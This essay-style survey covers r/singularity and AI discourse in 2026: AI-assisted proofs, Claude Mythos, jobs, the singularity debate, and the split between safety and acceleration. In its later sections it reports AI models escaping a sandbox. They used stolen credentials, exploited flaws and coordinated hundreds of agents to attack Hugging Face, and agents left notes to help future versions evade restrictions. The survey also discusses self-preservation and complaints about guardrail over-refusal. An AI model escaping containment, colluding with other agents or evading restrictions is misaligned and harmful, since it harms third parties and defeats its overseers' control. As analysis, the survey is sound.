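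In May OpenAI announced a result on a much better-known Erdős question, from 1946: if you put a number of dots on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements resembling a square grid were about the best possible. AI News (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model found a new family of arrangements that does better, and that the company stressed the model was general-purpose and not built for mathematics. According to The Lurk Report, members in a thread about an Erdős problem that spring tried to decide whether a result obtained with a model's help should change their timelines.

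Fortune (2026) covered another result in July, when a mathematician using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture. By then 16 researchers from 15 universities had published the Leiden Declaration, urging their profession to agree on rules for transparency, credit and peer review.

In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the distribution of prime numbers, and some people took this for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explained that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. The article served the same purpose as the New Year post on r/singularity and remained accurate for about three months.

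The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, was solved in September. It asks whether a smooth fluid flow can ever develop a "singularity", here meaning a point where the equations describing the flow break down. According to Kakaes, in *Transformation*, 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found one, and people immediately began arguing about who deserved the credit.

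On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. At New Year a member of the subreddit could reasonably deny that AI had solved "a number" of problems in a fortnight, but by October a model had solved or made progress on hundreds.

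On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis limits the error in a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs over the proof and confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

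Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of calculation. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, and their formulas are nearly the same. A computer can find the determinant quickly even for a large grid, but the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about both proofs on his blog and noted that each came with a version in Lean.

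Nobody seems to have recorded how r/singularity received the October manuscripts or the VP ≠ VNP proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, the only record is a November video post listed by the Hive Index and titled "AI Closes in on the Riemann Hypothesis". The wording suggests that a member shared it before the proof came out. News of the proof was hard to miss, since general news sites also covered it, including Euronews in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

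Membership figures show no rush of newcomers after the proof, since the number of new members in November was ordinary. The year's only jump in new members came in September, the month of the Navier–Stokes result, but much else happened in AI that month, and nobody has shown what caused the jump.

People outside the forum reacted much as its members do to a big release. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, Romero (2026) wrote that the Riemann proof "changes everything", then defended himself against the charge of exaggerating. After an earlier run of results, The Algorithmic Bridge had described much of mathematicians' response as "mad" or "sad", and some as optimistic. It also quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI, who pointed out that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics.

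These results bear on two old disagreements among members. One is whether AI does mathematics or only helps people do it. The Riemann proof is mixed evidence on this question. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The October manuscripts, which cover 372 problems, are less famous but better evidence that AI can do mathematics independently, because most of them began with a single prompt.

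The other disagreement is about how far success in mathematics carries over to other fields. A Lean proof settles an argument as almost nothing else on the forum can. Nobody has to trust Anthropic about the Riemann hypothesis, whereas in 2023 people had to decide whether to trust an anonymous account that said OpenAI had built AGI. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean tests whether each step follows logically from the ones before it, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. There is no equivalent of Lean for a drug for ageing, so the proofs are better evidence of how clever the models have become than of when such a drug will arrive.

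They have also left people with very little that is readable. Romero reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose but abandoned the result, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about a year and a half. Vinge expected people to become unable to follow events once machines were smarter than humans, and in this case mathematicians know that a statement is true but don't yet understand why.

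### Claude Mythos Preview

The forum's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in April is better documented. In the last days of March, members had already discussed reports that Anthropic was testing a model called Mythos. Their busiest thread about AI abilities was about an "architectural breakthrough" the company had supposedly made, though Generative AI Newsroom warned its readers to treat the claim as unconfirmed.

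Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not release it to the public. Instead, through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large companies and other organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before anyone else had a model as good at breaking into it. AI News collected the scores circulating on Twitter. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, Mythos scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of writing working attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice.

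Generative AI Newsroom listed at least five r/singularity threads about Mythos within a day. They covered its test scores, the claim that it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, a flaw it had found in the video software FFmpeg, Project Glasswing, and an experiment in which it broke out of a sealed test environment. The digest's summary of the experiment left out that the testers had told Mythos to escape, a detail included in the thread's title, which made the escape sound more alarming than it did on the forum.

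The digests record which threads were busy but not whether people were pleased, so we can only guess at the forum's mood that week. Mythos was unusual for enthusiasts because they could not try it themselves, as they had with GPT-4 and GPT-5, and had to rely on Anthropic's claims and a list of scores. Sceptics on Twitter suspected that the model had memorised some of the answers, and objected that nobody outside the company could check how it had reached them.

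The FFmpeg flaw was better evidence than the scores. It was 16 years old, and automated tests had reportedly run the faulty code millions of times without detecting the flaw. FFmpeg's developers acknowledged the fixes Anthropic sent, so people with no stake in Anthropic's success had confirmed at least one of the claims.

Other people on Twitter accepted the scores but disliked the decision. They expected the best models to be reserved for a few companies and governments, leaving everyone else as an "underclass". The complaint would have been familiar on r/singularity, where a member who wanted AI as fast as possible could be delighted that Mythos existed but annoyed that they couldn't use it. There was less reason for annoyance from June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with extra safeguards.

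Interest lasted at least another week. On 13 April, a thread on what Britain's AI Security Institute found when it tested Mythos was among the most discussed. Fifteen of the twenty daily summaries in Generative AI Newsroom's list for 26 March to 14 April mention Anthropic or Claude. In 2023, people on the forum who talked about "the best model" nearly always meant one of OpenAI's, but by the spring of 2026 readers could no longer safely assume that.

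### Robots, jobs and ownership

The Lurk Report's account of a month on the forum that spring begins with a humanoid robot that had finished a half-marathon faster than a human runner. The thread about it drew the biggest response of any robotics post. The newsletter counted 26 posts about robots, with more than 48,000 upvotes and 8,700 comments in total, or about 1,850 upvotes and 335 comments per post. The average post in 2023 and 2024 had 31 comments, so the newsletter must have counted mainly posts that did well.

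Many commenters were hard to impress. Under a post about a factory for humanoid robots, one person remarked that building them was easier than getting them to finish real tasks reliably. Under a video of Boston Dynamics' Atlas performing a trick, another had seen enough acrobatics and asked the company to "show it doing laundry and folding clothes". Some robots could already fold clothes, and in early April the AI company Hugging Face had published a detailed account of how they learned. Teaching them that one chore took eight two-armed machines and over 100 hours of human demonstrations.

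In a thread about drones and ground robots capturing enemy positions, one commenter thought the world was still far from the killer robots of the *Terminator* films but had entered "a new era of warfare".

The Lurk Report concluded from threads like these that members had moved from asking how clever AI was getting to asking who would put it to use, check its work and own it. The newsletter's other examples fit this conclusion. Members noticed mistakes in an AI-generated cartoon of nearly professional quality, but one expected the advantage to pass to "who has the best script". A post about textbook material written by ChatGPT led members to ask whether anyone was reviewing it. When someone tricked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, into sending $200,000, members treated it partly as a joke and partly as a warning about giving software control of money.

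This is one newsletter's reading of one month, based on threads its author chose. It includes no similar count from an earlier year, which it would need to show a change. In early 2023, members were already arguing about who would own AI. The daily digests from the weeks just before the newsletter's month also count slightly against the theory. Eight of the twenty summaries mention robots and about six mention jobs or the distribution of wealth, but most also mention new models, leaks and test scores. Members were interested in deployment, but they probably kept arguing about ability as well.

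Jobs came up repeatedly in digests from late March and April, which refer to figures on AI's effect on employment, companies rearranging their workforces around AI, and "labor-market pressure". In the second week of April, members spent several days discussing economic proposals linked to OpenAI. Generative AI Newsroom noted a debate about what a social contract should look like in an age of superintelligence. Two days later it listed threads about taxing AI wealth and sharing it out, and then it recorded a widely discussed thread on what OpenAI would offer in place of a basic income.

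Members had posted about basic income for years as something for after AGI. Now a company that hoped to build AGI was making its own proposals, and members could argue over the details and ask why the company was the one making them.

For programmers the question was already practical. In January an OpenAI engineer reportedly said that AI wrote all of his new code, and *Redsum Intelligence* (2026), another automated digest, summarised the argument that followed on r/OpenAI. Some commenters called the claim hype. Others agreed that models were very good at routine code but thought that people still had to design large systems and find subtle mistakes. r/singularity may have reacted differently, since more of its users look forward to the end of compulsory work.

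### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

On 25 July the *Relentless* podcast published an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that he had been waiting for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". Musk wrote much the same on Twitter. A few days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and the press interpreted Altman's remark in light of that news.

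Altman used the word differently from Vinge and Kurzweil. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted Kurzweil's unmistakable break in history with Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which change is gradual and daily life still looks normal. In that essay Altman had already placed humanity past the "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was a little more cautious in May and spoke of standing in the "foothills" of the singularity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* pointed out that neither man had named a threshold for deciding whether it had begun. Without one, the claim that a gradual singularity is under way is hard to test, because any new ability can be taken as a sign of it.

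Within days, two University of Sydney academics, Riemer and Peter (2026), replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argued that the singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that current models do neither. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from it. Making a better model takes another training run, with new data, many chips and people to start it.

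All of that can be true without settling much, because Good's argument was about a machine that designs a better machine, and a model can help design its successor without changing its own parameters. Riemer and Peter accept that models already write code and produce training data for later systems, but reply that people still start and direct the process. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work people still do. That share can shrink a little every month, and the fact that a model's parameters are frozen doesn't show when it has become small enough to matter.

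Their second argument was that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. A model can draft a contract better than nearly anyone and still fail at something a child finds easy, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether the model or a person is more intelligent. This is a good reason to distrust any announcement that machines have "passed" us, but a weaker reason to expect no upheaval, because a machine that was excellent at AI research could still set off the process Good described, even if it was hopeless at everyday tasks.

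Tom's Hardware argued that in an intelligence explosion each unit of computing power should yield more and more ability, but that OpenAI's bill for running its models had grown fourfold in 2025. A total bill can't show whether ability per unit is rising, since the bill also grows when more people use the product or ask it to do longer jobs. The same article mentions a cheaper Chinese model that, given three attempts, matched OpenAI's at finding known security flaws, which doesn't suggest that ability was becoming more expensive.

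Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, set a different condition. He would want to see an AI that chose its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas the models in the Hugging Face incident were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

There is no record of how r/singularity responded to Altman's claim, though few groups had spent as long arguing about the word "singularity". The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 26, 2026* (2026), an enthusiast's newsletter, agreed with Altman and announced that the singularity was now "the news cycle". DAIR's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Episode 85* mocked his claim along with recent essays by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Most readers commenting at Tom's Hardware took Altman's claim for salesmanship, and one called it "a marketing singularity". The top item that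 week in AI Signal's *AI Reddit Digest* (2026), which covers several AI forums, was a joke post on r/ClaudeAI, written as if by Claude, complaining that its human had become forgetful and kept asking questions it had already answered.

r/singularity's members had reasons to lean either way. Many would have liked Altman to be right, and the mathematics of that summer gave them something to point to. But he had also told them in 2023 that AGI had been achieved and then that he was joking, and had asked his followers in 2025 to cut their expectations a hundredfold. A person who believed each of his statements in turn would have had a confusing three years.

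By November, people were using the word "singularity" even more loosely. *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026), a post on the conservative discussion site Free Republic, reports that Musk welcomed the singularity twice on 22 November, once because superintelligence had arrived and once because of a safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. According to one post title on r/singularity that month, Anthropic expected "a hard takeoff in knowledge work next year". A takeoff limited to office work and expected the following year is a much milder idea than the hard takeoff of the older literature, though it would still be a shock to office workers.

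### The fall in AI shares

Meanwhile, technology shares were falling. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. According to Reuters, investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, what they would earn from it, and whether the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Chip shares fell the most. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. calculated that their main index lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

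The Riemann proof came fifteen days after the worst of the selling. Share prices and technical progress could move in opposite directions because share prices depend on expected profits. If models improve quickly but competition forces their makers to sell them cheaply, users gain and shareholders may not. Railways and the internet both kept spreading after the investors who had paid for them lost their money.

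A long slump could still delay AGI even if every technical idea worked, because training a large model takes a lot of money that somebody has to lend or invest. Members are therefore mistaken to say either that a crash would prove AI was hype or that it wouldn't matter at all.

It is hard to tell from the surviving material whether members of r/singularity generally keep the two apart. A post around New Year argued that productivity gains from AI agents would stop the bubble from bursting. The poster called the investment a bubble but wanted America to continue with it anyway, which suggests they had considered the difference but expected technical success to rescue the investors. Two titles survive from November. One jokingly proposes that the chip makers Nvidia and AMD hire each other's chief executives, with the result "AI bubble cancelled". The other is a sad remark by somebody who had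 just sold a stock, and doesn't indicate whether the price then rose or fell.

The Hive Index sorts some posts by theme, and the second of these posts was the only one it filed under "Money Talk" that month. The sorting is crude, since it missed the joke about the bubble. But if the worst day for technology shares in a year had badly frightened members, more than one such post would probably have appeared.

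### News and jokes in November

The same listing is the best available sample of what people were posting late in the year. It gives the label on 67 posts:

| Label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 31 | 46% |
| Meme | 11 | 16% |
| Discussion | 11 | 16% |
| Shitposting | 9 | 13% |
| Video | 5 | 7% |

Most posts in the largest group are news. One was about an air traffic tool that American regulators had just introduced, and another reported that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket expected Google to have the best model at the end of the year. Outside that group, posts labelled Discussion include a report of a Microsoft email failure and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that his company doesn't drop hints about its models in advance. Several others are gossip about people in the industry.

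Posts with a joke label make up 30% of the 67 posts in the Hive Index's sample. The share of jokes is a little higher, because at least one of the videos was a joke about Y2K, the date bug that people feared would crash the world's computers in 2000. But the sample is very small for a forum that received about 2,400 posts a month in 2024 and 2025, and the Hive Index doesn't explain how it chose the posts. Even if it had chosen them at random, the true share with a joke label could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%.

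It also lists words that came up often. "Hate" appeared in 17 posts, "tired" in 14, "worst" in 10 and "singularity" in 8. These counts are weak evidence of members' mood, because a post complaining about people who hate AI counts towards "hate" as much as a post by someone who hates it.

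## Alignment concern and the breakaway of r/accelerate

Members of r/singularity who agree that superintelligence is coming can still disagree about whether to hurry towards it. The moderators said in the forum's old description that they wanted deliberate action to make the singularity benefit humanity, but people on every side think their own policy would do that.

Most posts on r/singularity are about subjects other than AI safety. None of the 22 posts on the front page one day in spring 2024 was plainly about losing control of AI, though two were about privacy. Among the 21 posts in *r/singularity · Thursday, January 1, 2026*, one offered a set of ethical rules for AI and invited readers to break it, and another was about AI-made videos urging Poland to leave the European Union. On both days, the posts were mainly product news, predictions and jokes. Two days are a tiny sample, however,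 and members also argue about danger in the comments on posts about other subjects.

### Slowing down to avoid extinction

The argument that AI could kill everyone starts from the assumption that people will build systems far more capable than themselves, able to carry out long plans in the world. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system has the goals its makers intended. If its goals were different, it would have reasons to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no risk of being switched off. A capable enough system would win the resulting conflict. Companies should therefore slow down or stop until somebody knows how to give a system the right goals.

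"Instrumental convergence" is the usual name for the tendency to seek resources and self-preservation, whatever the final goal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, includes it among its key terms. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same basic argument and denies that it depends on a sudden takeoff. A member who expects gradual progress therefore hasn't answered the argument, although gradual progress would give people more chances to notice and fix problems.

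The assumption about goals is the easiest to attack. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and then from people's corrections, and they usually behave decently. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett thinks the simplest explanation for GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour is that good conduct carries over from training to new situations, much as other learned abilities do. Barnett finds this more plausible than the possibility that GPT-4 was hiding other motives.

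GPT-4's good behaviour is only limited evidence about how a model that people can't correct would behave, because everyone who tested GPT-4 could switch it off. If good conduct also carries over to much more capable systems, the case for expecting AI to cause extinction loses its main support.

### Hurrying to save lives

Some members who hope that AI will cure disease and ageing argue that every year of delay means more deaths. The strength of this argument depends on numbers that the people making it often leave out.

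About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If superintelligence ended all these deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. That assumption is far too generous, but it puts the argument in its strongest form. If skipping the delay made human extinction more likely, each added percentage point of risk would mean 82 million more deaths on average, or 1% of the world population.

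| Extinction risk added by not waiting a year | Expected deaths from that risk | Choice that costs fewer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | hurry |
| 0.5 | 41 million | hurry |
| 0.73 | 60 million | equal |
| 2 | 164 million | wait |
| 10 | 820 million | wait |

Statisticians know the number of annual deaths quite accurately, but opinions about the added risk run from zero to tens of percentage points, so the argument depends mainly on the risk estimate. The medical assumption has less effect. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even point would fall from 0.73 to about 0.37 percentage points. It would fall much further if future people also count, since extinction would prevent all of their lives.

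The case for a delay depends on how much risk it would remove, which can be small even when the total risk is large. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 20% but think a year's pause would lower it only to 19.9%, because competitors would carry on and researchers would learn little. The pause would then save 8 million lives and lose up to 60 million, so this person should oppose it. Someone who puts the risk at only 2% but expects a year of safety research to halve it should support the pause, which would save 82 million lives. A pause could even increase the risk if it let a more careless developer take the lead.

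The calculation also differs for individuals. A person who cares only about their own survival should accept an added risk up to their chance of dying that year, which in a rich country is around 2% at age 70 and 0.1% at 25. Two members with the same beliefs about AI could therefore disagree about a pause because of their ages.

A pause on the most powerful general models also needn't stop anyone from using existing AI to design drugs, so the number of deaths it caused could be well below any of these figures.

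### Expecting superintelligence to be kind

Some optimists see no need to choose between safety and speed. They argue that a superintelligence would understand ethics better than we do, and that whoever understands what is right will do it, so a superintelligence would be benevolent.

Understanding a value is different from caring about it. A con artist can understand a victim's hopes and use that knowledge to rob them. A superintelligence could likewise pass any exam in moral philosophy without caring about morality. Some philosophers hold that anyone who truly grasps that an act is wrong has a motive to avoid it, but others dispute this even for people, and it would be strange to rely on it for a machine.

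Barnett's optimism has a better foundation because it rests on how people train models and doesn't assume that intelligence produces kindness by itself. Barnett compares advanced AI to genetically engineered people, who would probably work within existing institutions even if they were much cleverer than everyone else. That seems right about the people, but they would have human bodies and parents, and would presumably want friends. The two sides disagree about whether training gives a model anything equivalent.

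### Fear of the owners

Other members worry more about an obedient AI than a disobedient one. Its owners would have workers, researchers and perhaps soldiers who never refuse an order, so a government or company that owned one would need hardly anyone's cooperation and have little reason to listen to anyone. Some experts have similar priorities. When asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* said the most pressing current danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

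The usual remedy is to publish models so that anyone can run them. However, nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to be good at designing weapons. And a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous whether one company or everybody had it.

This fear is easy to find on r/singularity. AI Signal's selection of 30 Reddit threads for the week to 21 July 2026 included five from the forum. One was about the Jacobian conjecture, and the other four were about restrictions on AI or who should control it. In one of those four, which scored 1,205, members attacked an OpenAI official who had reportedly said that a future with AI as a public good would be dystopian. Another reported that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to use the government to eliminate their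 open competitors.

People who distrust AI companies often distrust their warnings too, since a frightening account of AI can justify rules that only a large company can afford to follow. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas acknowledge that the story of existential risk has value for companies in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024). That is a good reason to check a company's warnings, but it doesn't make them false.

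### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the major companies did not stop.

Besides accelerationists, researchers who study discrimination and other harms that AI was already causing criticized the letter, according to Bristow and colleagues. These researchers thought it drew attention away from existing harms to speculative dangers. On the generous assumptions above, a six-month pause would lead to 30 million deaths. The actual number would have been much lower, because nobody expected superintelligent medicine by the end of 2023 and the pause would not have applied to existing models. But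 six months was also little time to learn how to align a superintelligence, so the benefit may have been small too.

Qi and colleagues' data cover the weeks around the letter but record only whether comments were positive or negative, so they can't show how many members wanted a pause.

### Departures from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, left the company in May 2024. OpenAI had set up the team the previous July to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team lasted less than a year. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Other safety staff left during the year, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the group that wrote *AI 2027*.

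Both sides could cite the departures in support of their views. That July the editor of AI News commented that Sutskever had left because he thought superintelligence was within reach but disagreed with the company about safety. A worried reader will notice the disagreement, while an enthusiast can take the comment as expert confirmation that superintelligence is near.

The one direct observation of how r/singularity changed in the following months is a LessWrong comment from around January 2025. A user called Convolutions wrote that the forum had become "much more safety-pilled" (more persuaded by safety arguments) than six months earlier. Convolutions welcomed this and thought that even traditionally accelerationist communities were changing their minds as they looked at the facts. This is one person's impression, and some of the new caution may have come from new members, since 1.8 million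 people joined the forum in 2024.

Members remained curious about Sutskever, who later founded the company Safe Superintelligence. When Nvidia invested in it in July 2026, AI Signal described people on r/singularity speculating about what he would build with ten times as much computing power.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train models without designing what goes on inside them, and so can't choose a model's goals with any precision. They think a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival. Yudkowsky had written down the principles of Singularitarianism in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible.

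The book calls for an international ban, which fits its argument better than a short pause would. If superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone whenever it comes, waiting six months saves almost nobody. A delay has to last until people can make superintelligence safe and has to apply to every country, which makes the proposal very hard to carry out. Critics can also accept that training is imprecise but doubt that the goals it produces are almost always deadly.

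Four months after the book's publication, Redsum Intelligence's *Strategic AI Intelligence Briefing* (2026), an automated digest from January, ranked worry about safety first among the themes on several AI forums, including r/singularity. But its description of this theme combines deepfakes, manipulation, lost jobs and AI that tries to preserve itself. Only the last has much to do with the book, and the digest doesn't give separate results for r/singularity.

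### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an automated attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access, and had removed the guardrails that normally make them refuse such work.

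According to accounts collected by AINews (2026), the models then exploited a flaw in the service that supplied software to the sandbox, gained wider permissions and moved to a machine with an internet connection. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of solutions to the test, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on its servers.

The scale became clear only later. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for the testing organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) explains that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

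The agents showed no wish to harm anyone. They sought access and allies because these were useful for a narrow task, as instrumental convergence predicts. The attack is evidence for that part of the argument about extinction, but weaker evidence for the rest, since OpenAI could still shut the agents down. It is also evidence against the view that good behaviour follows from intelligence, because these were among the most intelligent models in existence and they cheated.

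AINews lists a large Reddit thread about OpenAI's admission, in which people compared the attack to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment and to AI "doomer" scenarios. The list combines r/singularity with several other forums, so the thread may not have been on r/singularity. On r/LocalLLaMA, whose members run models on their own computers, a post about the attack drew 255 comments. AGI Agent's *LLM Daily* (2026) describes them as ranging from alarm to jokes that OpenAI was boasting about its model's power. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that reactions outside Reddit included both panic and accusations of a marketing stunt.

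By the following week r/singularity may have moved on. The digest AI Signal included four r/singularity threads, none about the break-in, and the highest-scoring was about a robot that had stopped working mid-presentation. The thread with the most alarmed tone in the digest, about OpenAI agents leaving notes to help future versions of themselves get around restrictions, came from r/ChatGPT. But software chose these threads and could easily have missed a busy discussion.

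The best-documented argument on r/singularity that month was that guardrails were too strict. Hugging Face said that commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack, so it had used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. There were similar complaints that American models had refused to fix security flaws that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, then fixed. Sacks concluded that guardrails were making American models less competitive. A thread about this scored 1,580 on r/singularity, and AINews reports that commenters largely agreed with him.

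A member could reasonably want public models to refuse less and OpenAI to keep its experimental models under much better control, since a chatbot's refusals and a laboratory's security are separate protections. Anger about guardrails therefore doesn't have to mean indifference to safety, even so soon after an attack by models without guardrails.

### The breakaway forum

The founders of r/accelerate wanted somewhere to discuss AI without the people they call "decels", short for decelerationists. They felt that r/singularity had filled up with members who feared AI, disliked it or doubted that it was progressing. *e/acc towards what?*, a critique of the accelerationist movement, objects to the label, arguing that the movement's opponents may want much faster progress but in a different direction.

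Several forums of this kind exist. Notifier's list of January 2026 includes one with 125 members that bans "decels" and even "neutrals", and another with 30,911 members whose description opens with "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" The list omits the forums' names, but the larger one may well be r/accelerate.

A departure on this scale hardly affects r/singularity's membership, since 31,000 is less than 1% of 3.8 million, but it could affect what people read there. The Georgetown students' data work out at about 83,000 comments a month. Suppose half of these were enthusiastic about AI, and a thousand enthusiasts who each wrote ten comments a month stopped posting. The enthusiastic share would drop from 50% to 43%. The forum would then seem gloomier to the remaining enthusiasts, and some of them might leave too.

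This may be part of what Convolutions noticed, though nobody has measured it. People can also post in both subreddits, and anyone who did would have changed nothing on r/singularity.

Excluding sceptics left r/accelerate with a different problem, users who had delusions about AI. In 2025 its moderators announced that they had quietly banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. The number of such users had risen that month. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, a moderator blamed chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery) that encourage unstable people. This explanation is plausible because OpenAI had released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April, shortly before these delusions began to attract attention.

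The figure comes from the moderators, who judged users by their posts and did not diagnose them. Some of the banned users may have been joking or merely eccentric. The line is hard to draw on a forum where it is normal to expect godlike machines within a few years, because claiming that such a machine has already spoken to you is not far from what other members believe. A sceptic might have told these users they were wrong, but r/accelerate had banned sceptics. A ban also protects the forum more than the banned user, who can go back to the chatbot that agreed with them.

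The warning is more persuasive because it came from people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and had nothing to gain from calling it harmful.

### Too reckless and too gloomy

Safety researchers tend to see r/singularity as accelerationist, while accelerationists see it as full of pessimists. Both can be right, because each group is comparing the subreddit with its own community. Suppose that 70% of people on a safety forum would support a pause in AI development, compared with 25% on r/singularity and nobody on r/accelerate. A visitor from the safety forum would find r/singularity reckless, and a visitor from r/accelerate would disagree with a quarter of its members about a pause.

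They may also notice different opinions held by the same person. A member might expect AGI by 2029, hope it will cure ageing, and believe that OpenAI will use it to enrich its shareholders. The first two opinions sound accelerationist and the third sounds hostile, but the three are consistent. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point about the wider debate, in which people disagree on many separate questions, such as how fast AI is improving, whether companies have too much power and whether open models are dangerous. Once people sort themselves into rival groups, they stereotype each other more easily and lose sight of people with mixed views, and a forum that bans neutrals speeds this up.

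Outside observers see the two camps as closely related. Some critics of the industry use the acronym TESCREAL to group singularitarians and effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, as branches of one ideology. Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, compares the fight between accelerationists and doomers to a religious schism. The comparison fits because both sides believe that superintelligence is possible, probably near, and more important than almost anything else, so people who think it is all hype have little reason to join either.

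One r/singularity thread from July 2026 shows how mixed the forum's opinions are. The Trump administration was considering a ban on advanced Chinese models, and the poster asked, "Decel move?", using the insult favored by the accelerationists who had left the forum because of its decels. According to AINews, the leading comments treated the proposal as protection for OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenters opposed a restriction on AI, as accelerationists would, but they did so because they distrusted the two companies building it fastest.

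## Members' AGI forecasts and what happened

r/singularity has held a prediction thread every New Year for a decade, in which members discuss when AGI, ASI and the singularity will arrive. Nobody seems to have published a count of the answers, and Reddit keeps most outside software away from the originals. A table of members' median dates for 2022 to 2026, with the number of people who replied, therefore can't be drawn up from public sources.

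*r/singularity · Thursday, January 1, 2026* summarises the tenth thread's opening post but none of its replies, and it gives no dates. According to the digest, the post said that people used to ask whether generative AI was real progress and now asked how well it could plan, use tools and finish a job. Another thread from the same two days was about which predictions were "going to age like milk".

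Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because the people who answer prediction threads are probably more interested in predictions than the rest of the forum. Also, a member who wrote "in two years" every December would have given ten different dates by now, even though their estimate of the time remaining stayed the same.

The forecasts that can be checked come from other groups and from commentators whom enthusiasts follow. Members could have read these forecasts at the time, but that doesn't establish what members themselves believed.

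### What other groups expected

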